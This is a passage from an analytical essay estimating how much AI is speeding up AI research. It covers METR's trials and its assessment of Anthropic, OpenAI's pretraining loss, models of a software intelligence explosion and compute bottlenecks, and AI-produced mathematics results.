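where *U* is researcher uplift, *M* is how many times code output has grown and *β* is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets *β* at one half, roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable, so the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be and that AI helps with nothing except code.

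The uplift depends heavily on *β*. If Anthropic's researchers spent only a third of their time coding, as Narayanan estimates software engineers did, the uplift would be the cube root of 8, which is 2.

The formula also assumes that extra code stays fairly useful even when nothing else increases. Kwa therefore tried a more general one with a parameter, σ, for how easily code can take the place of a researcher's other work. With *β* at one half, the answer hardly changes:

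| σ | How many times faster researchers code | Share of time they now spend coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitute) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (good substitute) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers soon have enough of it and spend most of their time on other things, so they would produce 8 times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller gain in speed is enough. The differences in coding speed and in time spent coding nearly cancel out.

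Kwa points out that this is a mathematical coincidence, which holds best when code output has grown about 7.4 times. It doesn't hold for Anthropic's newer figure of 45 times, for which the same formulas give an uplift of 3.7 if σ is 0.5, 6.7 if it is 1 and 12.2 if it is 2. The newer figure is therefore a less reliable guide to researchers' productivity, even though it is larger.

The weakest assumption is that new code is as valuable as old code. In an early METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines for comparable tasks. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, its useful output has grown only about 4.4 times. Kwa also accounts for AI speeding up important code less than trivial code, and gets an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

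Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than this. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It more than tripled in the next six months, although the newer models didn't write noticeably longer code. But people may also be writing more code that they hardly need. For example, staff at METR have redone a project's whole statistical method just for one check. Writing code with AI is also fun, so people may write some of it for enjoyment rather than because it advances research.

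Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree, and Claude, rather than another person, checked the mathematics. I trust the argument's general conclusion, that eightfold growth in useful code is hard to reconcile with a tiny uplift, more than the number.

Research also needs computing power, so Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested estimating its acceleration by raising researcher uplift to the power of 0.55. By that rule, an uplift of 2.83 would make research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

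### Trials and surveys

A randomised trial avoids most of these assumptions because it compares similar tasks with and without AI. METR ran one between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools have since improved greatly and the slowdown no longer applies, but the developers' error is still a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed.

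METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the first trial, and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included zero.

By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made the trial's results unreliable. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who did said they left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. AI helps most with tasks like these, so METR thinks the results probably understate the benefit. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once couldn't easily say how long each task had taken.

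METR then ran a survey, which people can answer without giving up AI. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the medians on three questions about the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2 times. People may be using AI for quick but not very important tasks, such as making an interactive dashboard for their data, which would explain the difference.

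Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR examined seven people who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also contain too many enthusiasts.

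Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In March 2026 their median estimate was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would make AI as valuable to Anthropic as having its technical staff do everything, including thinking and holding meetings, four times as fast, and calls this very unlikely. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October staff put the gain from their best internal model at about 12 times. The estimates came from emoji responses to informal Slack polls, and METR treated them as very loose evidence.

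### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic starts with how quickly new models are improving, which should be faster than before if AI is speeding up research a lot.

A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data covered unreleased models, but the team did not try those models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

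METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's two explanations for the difference. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks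 less than other companies do.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have sped up less.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. METR also thinks other factors played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, so the 80% applies to the pace in October 2026, not to the whole year's extra progress.

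According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" there. So any acceleration currently comes mostly from AI that helps people do research.

People outside Anthropic and METR can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, because it might help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. The conclusion could still be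 right, but the public has only an index whose result depends heavily on the method, and METR's word that the redacted evidence supports a similar figure.

### A jump or a faster trend

A year of unusually fast progress can come from one big jump or from a steadily faster pace. METR's new trend for Anthropic is about 29 points a year on the index, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. A single model 14 points better than expected, followed by progress at the old rate, would also add up to about 29 points in the first year, but only about 15 in the next.

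Mowshowitz accepts that the data from public models alone could reflect a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying pace. The unreleased models make that hard to believe because they continue the faster trend. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Progress may have both jumped and sped up. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. There are too few models to tell whether this version or METR's is right. The steeper trend would still be a large acceleration, but part of the year's progress would have come from a jump that Anthropic might not repeat.

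### Progress also sped up before AI could help much

AI progress had accelerated once before, when AI agents were too weak to be the likely cause. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) examined four measures of ability: Epoch AI's own capabilities index, METR's time horizons, a set of mathematics tests and WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well they predicted later results.

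Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. The best explanation was a separate trend for reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. They started higher than other models and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Developers had begun to use much more reinforcement learning and to give models more computing power for each answer. WeirdML may have shown no acceleration because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not trained for.

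A new training method can double the rate of progress without AI assistance. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running LessWrong thread, suggests that this is what METR saw at Anthropic. The 2024 acceleration happened at OpenAI, not Anthropic, whose own trend became about twice as steep in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once, at different times.

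This objection is serious because it explains both the size and the timing of the change, and METR itself thinks that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. But it doesn't explain why METR, after seeing the private data, came to believe that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October. The next few models should help to settle the question. OpenAI's progress accelerated in 2024 and then stayed roughly steady at the new rate. Reasoning training is the better explanation if Anthropic's progress does the same, and AI assistance is the better explanation if it keeps getting faster as the models that help with research improve.

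### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's data cover a different stage of training, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning can't affect this figure because it comes after pretraining.

In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

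A late pretraining effort could explain this, although late-arriving reasoning training can't. In *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming together at once. OpenAI may have solved its technical problems, applied two years of human ideas and used chips that it hadn't been able to use well before. The loss would then fall quickly for a while even if AI had contributed nothing. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, only that any other explanation has to be more convincing.

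Lower loss also doesn't translate directly into ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. General capability indices also show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Until somebody tests that idea, the loss data are better evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved than that its research as a whole sped up sevenfold.

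### How much faster researchers would have to be

If AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so all the extra progress has to come from better algorithms. Finding them takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, making algorithms improve three times as fast without more computing power for experiments takes 3 × 3 = 9 times as much labour.

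Cotra estimates the required uplift at about 4 to 9. It may now be closer to 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. An uplift of 10 would be like giving every researcher ten days for each calendar day. Kwa's lower figure of 3.5 excludes the contribution of training compute.

The result is extremely sensitive to the acceleration one starts from. The table applies Cotra's two steps to the different estimates for Anthropic. The calculation assumes that compute and algorithms previously contributed equally to progress, and that AI caused the whole acceleration.

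| Acceleration of overall progress | Acceleration of algorithmic progress | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's methods) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1.63 (dprkay's jump and faster trend) | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 2.8 | 7.8 |
| 2.9 (highest of METR's methods) | 4.8 | 23 |

Cotra notes that an uplift of about 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in October. But the values in the table range from 1.4 to 23, so almost any answer from the staff would have matched some version of the calculation. The low end is close to what ordinary technical workers reported in METR's survey.

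### Compute, staff, training methods or AI

METR is confident about ruling out only one of the rival explanations, faster growth in training compute. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, likewise attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. This doesn't settle whether people or AI systems found those algorithms.

A company could also speed up progress without any help from AI by moving existing chips from safety work to capabilities experiments. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided compute between the two, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. No public evidence shows whether Anthropic moved chips in this way.

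One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. But the old trend already included a growing staff, so hiring could explain a change only if it had sped up. An acceleration of 1.1 would take about 1.4 times as much labour as the old trend would have provided, which a fast-growing company could perhaps hire. An acceleration of 1.9 would take nearly eight times as much labour, and an even larger increase in staff, since eight researchers rarely get eight times as much done as one. Hiring could therefore explain a small acceleration, but not the one METR thinks most likely.

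The contribution of new training methods is much harder to separate from AI's. Another researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more of them. If one of those experiments led to a better way of training models, the gain would come from both the method and the AI that made it quick to test. Gains from reinforcement learning that people had planned years earlier wouldn't depend on AI in this way, but they would look the same in benchmark scores.

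METR's 80% figure allows a rough estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI speeds it up by a factor of about 1.6. If the true share is 40%, that factor is only about 1.2. Public data can't rule out either share.

A company could narrow down how much AI speeds up its research with an experiment that doesn't take AI away from anyone. Developers in METR's second trial objected to working without AI, but Anthropic could instead give each new internal model to half of its research teams a month before the others. Both groups would have access to the same chips, hiring and training methods, so comparing how much they achieved in that month would show how much the new model adds over the previous one.

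## Whether automated AI research would keep accelerating

If AI has roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic, as METR believes, that could be a single step up or the start of a long acceleration. AI research could keep accelerating because better AI finds better algorithms, which make the next AI systems better. Most technologies have some feedback of this kind. Engineers use computers to design chips, for example, but progress in chips still needed more engineers every year. So the dispute is about how strong the feedback in AI research would be.

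Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that progress would probably keep accelerating once AI research was automated. They start from AI systems that can run the whole cycle of AI research without people and are numerous enough to speed up progress at once. Each software improvement would then make the AI researchers more productive, but it would also use up one of the easier ideas. If the productivity gains outweighed the loss of easy ideas, AI could become dramatically better within months without any new chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion.

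### Work that AI doesn't speed up

Until AI can do all of the research, the parts it can't do limit the gain. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work 10 times as fast. The other 20% takes as long as before, and the 80% now takes only 8% of the old total. The project therefore needs 28% of the old time and goes about 3.6 times as fast. If AI did its 80% instantly, the project would still need 20% of the old time. It could never go more than 5 times as fast, however large *s* became.

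Giving AI more of the work can speed up the whole more than making AI faster at the work it already does. If *s* stays at 10 and *p* rises from 80% to 90%, the whole goes 5.3 times as fast, which is above the ceiling of 5 that applies when *p* stays at 80%.

The formula assumes that people move to the remaining work as soon as AI frees them. If a laboratory had 80 programmers and 20 people who choose and judge experiments, and AI did all the programming instantly, the laboratory would at first be no faster, because the 20 would be as busy as ever. If the 80 programmers then learned to do this work as well as the other 20, five times as many people would be doing it, and the laboratory would reach the fivefold ceiling. It would fall short if the programmers had poor judgement, or if the remaining 20% was mostly time spent waiting for chips.

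A laboratory can also raise the ceiling by doing research differently. When code takes almost no effort to write, a researcher can try ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which is best. How much this helps depends on Kwa's σ, which measures how well the accelerated work can replace the rest. The formula above applies when σ is 0 and no replacement is possible. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling in the example rises from 5 to 25. If σ is 1, there is no ceiling, but doing 80% of the work 10 times as fast still makes the whole only 6.3 times as fast.

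### When each doubling comes sooner than the last

Full automation would remove the human bottleneck, and diminishing returns would then matter most. The returns to research effort, *r*, are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. When efficiency doubles, a company needs half as much computing power to get the same result, so it could run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips.

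One doubling of efficiency requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), and so does the next. The extra effort needed is therefore 2^(1/*r*) times as large each time. But once AI does all the research, and the amount it does grows in step with software efficiency, the effort it puts in each month has also doubled. So each doubling takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. If *r* is 1.2, this is about 0.89, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.8, it is about 1.19, and progress slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month.

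| *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 0.35 months | 6.3 months |
| 1 | The same | 1 month | 10 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 4.8 months | 25 months |

If *r* stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about nine months. That can't happen, so *r* would have to fall at some point as good ideas ran out. Nobody knows whether it would fall after three doublings or thirty.

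With an *r* below 1, progress would keep slowing down, but it could still be much faster than today's if automation started it off fast enough. Even in the bottom row, ten doublings, which make software about 1,000 times as efficient, take only two years. They would take nearly four at the recent rate of about sixfold a year given in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

### Estimates of *r*

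AI doesn't yet do all the research, so researchers estimate *r* from the years when people did it. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, *r* is 1. Eth and Davidson took rates of software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science and used the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, which means an *r* above 1.

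*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) gives a lower estimate of *r*, about 1, because the software efficiency, staff and chips of AI companies had all roughly tripled each year. But it also lists other estimates of software progress, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher one. The next table shows what each estimate would mean for *r* if effort tripled every year.

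| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in software efficiency | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Leading models (Epoch AI) | 6 times | 1.6 |
| All stages of training | 10 times | 2.1 |
| Later models catching up with earlier ones (MIRI) | 16–60 times | 2.5–3.7 |

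The last row is the least useful guide to progress at the frontier. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that it depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models could easily beat those models. Without that row, *r* still ranges from 0.4 to 2.1. At 0.4, each doubling would take more than three times as long as the last, and at 2.1 it would take 30% less time.

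The growth of research effort is uncertain too. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out of their estimate because they didn't know how much of total research spending it represented. If effort is now growing tenfold a year, software efficiency must also grow tenfold a year to keep *r* at 1. So faster progress today doesn't show that *r* has risen, because companies may be putting in much more effort.

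### How much each better model has to help

AI progress could start to sustain its own acceleration before AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues define "self-sustaining acceleration" as AI progress that would keep accelerating even if computing power and the number of researchers stayed fixed. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it for anything from slight feedback to growth without human help.

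Their condition multiplies *r* by two other numbers, the growth in research effort that comes from more capable AI and the growth in AI ability that comes from more efficient software. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. If *r* is 1, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by about 15% to meet the condition. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive.

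This is the same mathematics as before in different units. On their figures, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points and each point raises research effort by 15%, so one doubling of efficiency roughly doubles research effort.

So far the gains seem to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive by spring 2026, as they reported, their productivity would have risen by about 9% per point, or only about 4% if the true figure was twofold. The gain for research as a whole would be smaller than the gain in staff productivity.

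The staff's October estimate of a twelvefold gain doesn't change this much. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives scores on Anthropic's own version of the index of 140.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 181.8 for an unreleased model from September. If the staff had the unreleased model in mind, a twelvefold gain over 41 points is about 6% a point. The two indices may not have exactly the same scale, but 6% is well short of 15%.

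However, the 15% threshold is no more certain than *r*. If software efficiency grows sixfold a year while effort triples, the threshold falls to just over 9%, slightly above the gain implied by the staff's fourfold estimate. If efficiency grows tenfold, the threshold falls to about 7%, and that gain would be enough. The paper's finding that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends on one of the lower estimates of software progress, though the paper also accepts the staff's estimate, which may be too high.

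Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and they think the gain per point is rising. In METR's *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a short note on the paper, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. They know of several things that could stop one but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

The paper describes a possible "growth spurt" that soon ends. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from code that AI is good at optimising and half from parts it can't improve. Even if AI reduced the first half to nothing, training would be only twice as efficient, for the same reason that the project in the first example could go only five times as fast. Some code also has a natural limit. For example, code that already runs at 50% of a chip's theoretical speed can only become twice as fast.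 This kind of code is easy to check, so the first few doublings could come quickly even if few more were possible.

### More researchers on the same chips

The main dispute is whether automated researchers could do much without more computing power for their experiments. Past growth in the number of human researchers is a poor guide, because the supply of chips grew at least as quickly. An automated laboratory could increase its research workforce a thousandfold within months, but its supply of chips would depend on how fast factories could make them.

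The result again depends on σ, which here measures how easily research labour can replace experiments. The table assumes that labour and compute start out equally important and that compute for experiments stays fixed.

| σ | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitute) | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
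| 2 (good substitute) | 4.3 times | 266 times |

In the top row, increasing the number of researchers a thousandfold would produce barely more research than increasing it tenfold. In the bottom row, a company could enormously increase the research it does by automating it, without buying more chips.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their two models gave conflicting answers. σ is hard to estimate partly because nobody outside the companies knows whether useful experiments have to get bigger as the companies' main models do.

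If small experiments are enough, better software helps overcome the shortage of chips. Eth and Davidson point out that algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient. A company whose software becomes four times as efficient could run four times as many experiments of the same quality. But if an experiment is informative only when it uses at least 1% of the compute that went into the company's largest model, the company could run no more experiments than before on a fixed stock of chips, however efficient its software became.

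Some algorithms work much better in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example using mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text. It might improve efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times as large, so a researcher who tested it only on a small scale could easily discard it. Davidson accepts that such algorithms also make estimates of *r* too high. Some of the efficiency gains that companies credit to new algorithms appeared only because the companies kept making their training runs larger, which they couldn't do with a fixed supply of chips.

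Davidson thinks the error is small, since companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. But a small error matters if *r* is close to 1. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company finds that its new algorithms are 3.3 times as efficient as last year's, but only 2.5 times as efficient when it tests them at last year's scale. If research effort tripled over the year, the correction would lower *r* from 1.1 to 0.83.

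*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and assumes that algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute, so its model rules out an explosion driven by software alone. That assumption is reasonable for forecasting what would happen if companies bought fewer chips, but it isn't evidence that such an explosion is impossible.

Training time could also slow the loop, since each new generation of models can take months to train. Eth and Davidson expect more efficient software to shorten the runs. This is plausible, but efficiency used to shorten a run can't also be used to improve the model. If a company's software becomes four times as efficient, it can train an equally good model in about three weeks instead of three months, spend the full three months on a better model, or train a somewhat better model in six weeks.

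Better data may contribute more to software progress than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiment covered only pretraining at a tiny scale, so the balance could be different in the largest models. If data does matter more, automated researchers would have to produce better data as well as better code. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining data may give only a one-time boost, but that AI could help build new tasks for reinforcement learning.

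### What Anthropic's training runs show

In December, Kaplan attributed most of the recent progress in Anthropic's models to better algorithms, which gives some support to both sides of the debate. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without a training run above that size.

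This is evidence against the idea that new algorithms pay off only when companies keep making their training runs much larger. It isn't decisive, because "most" allows exceptions. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic also hasn't published the compute for each model, so outsiders can't tell how quickly its training runs have grown.

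Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The final training run often uses only a small part of the total. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. Inference Magazine had guessed that companies use three times as much compute for training as for experiments. If the OpenAI estimate is closer to the truth, a model that took little compute to train may have depended on experiments that used a great deal of it.

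Anthropic's small training runs suggest that better algorithms can replace larger final runs, which weakens one version of the compute argument. They don't weaken the other version, because Anthropic wasn't working under a fixed budget for experiments, so the runs don't show that a company with such a budget could have found those algorithms.

The supply of chips would also grow, because better models earn more money, which pays for more chips, and those chips help to make better models. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop and expect it to be slower than the software loop. It could keep progress accelerating even if software alone couldn't, unless power, capital or local opposition to data centres held it back.

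### Measurements that could settle it

AI companies could reduce most of this uncertainty without revealing how their algorithms work. Davidson wants them to train models using their newest algorithms and the previous year's amount of compute, then publish the gain in efficiency. This measurement would exclude gains that come only from larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues also ask for several years of data on spending on researchers, experiments and internal use of AI, which would show how quickly research effort has grown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* now includes how the company allocates its compute, but a growth rate can't be calculated from a single snapshot.

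To estimate σ, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The question is easy to ask, but doubling is too small a change to give a useful estimate. In the model behind the table above, doubling labour on the same chips multiplies research effort by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if it is 2, a difference no manager could reliably detect.

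A tenfold increase would separate them clearly, at 1.8 and 4.3 times. Hiring ten times as many people just to test this would be impractical, but a company could give some randomly chosen teams ten times as many AI agents and the same budget for experiments. The agents would need to be good enough to stand in for researchers, because otherwise a poor result might only reflect their lack of ability. If teams with capable agents still achieved less than twice as much, a software explosion with a fixed supply of chips would look very unlikely.

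Anthropic could also test the 15% threshold by giving new models to some teams before others. Its best internal model in November scored 6.9 points above Claude Fable 5.2 on the company's index, according to 机器之心. At 15% a point, compounded, teams using that model would have to produce about 2.6 times as much research with the same chips as teams still using Fable 5.2.

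## What AI's results in mathematics show

Mathematics and theoretical computer science are where AI has come closest to matching human researchers, and on some problems it has overtaken them. In autumn 2026, AI systems settled questions that people had worked on for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. These results are the best evidence so far that AI can have important new ideas. They are weaker evidence about research in other fields, because a computer can check a proof far more reliably than it can judge an experiment.

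### OpenAI's 372 problems

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 open problems. Almost all of the results came from a simple prompt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the problems and proved special cases of another 27%.

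One of the problems was the Unique Games Conjecture. Many optimisation problems, such as splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them, are too hard to solve exactly on a large scale, so people look for good approximations. The conjecture implies that for many of these problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation method is also too hard. The theoretical computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. She told Aaronson, her husband, that the AI's proof used "a completely new bizarre code" (a way of encoding information) and that the paper was impossible to read without AI's help.

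About 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The rest need human readers to check them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also had to repair 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 20 November nobody had retracted an AI result with a Lean proof.

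### Why a 9% success rate is enough

The model solved or advanced 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it, or about 9%. It fully solved about 234, or 6%. These rates are for problems that nobody had solved before, and each attempt was cheap. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. In the table, failed attempts are assumed to cost as much as successful ones.

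| | At $100 an attempt | At $1,000 an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 attempts | $400,000 | $4 million |
| Each problem solved or advanced | $1,100 | $11,000 |
| Each full solution | $1,700 | $17,000 |

Even $17,000 is about two months' pay for a mathematician who earns $100,000 a year, and many of these problems had gone unsolved despite years of work. Failed attempts may have cost more, since a model that hasn't found a proof has no obvious point at which to stop. But if every attempt cost ten times as much, a full solution would still cost less than two years' pay.

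Cheap attempts would be much less useful if people had to pick out the good ones. If the model had produced 4,000 plausible proofs and an expert needed a week to check each, checking them all would take about 80 years of work, or 11 weeks for every problem solved or advanced. A proof in Lean removes most of this work, so failed attempts waste little more than computing time.

The success rate also depends on which problems people choose. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had earlier reported a rate of 45%, but the later, lower rate doesn't mean that its models got worse. The importance of the solved problems is a better guide to ability. The October results included 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics, and Leech and colleagues thought at least three were worthy of a Fields Medal, the discipline's best-known prize.

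### Results from other systems

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that even the best method for solving a logic puzzle called 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. The puzzle is to determine whether each variable can be set to true or false so that every condition on a list is satisfied, where each condition offers three ways to satisfy it. With 100 variables, there are 2^100 combinations to try.

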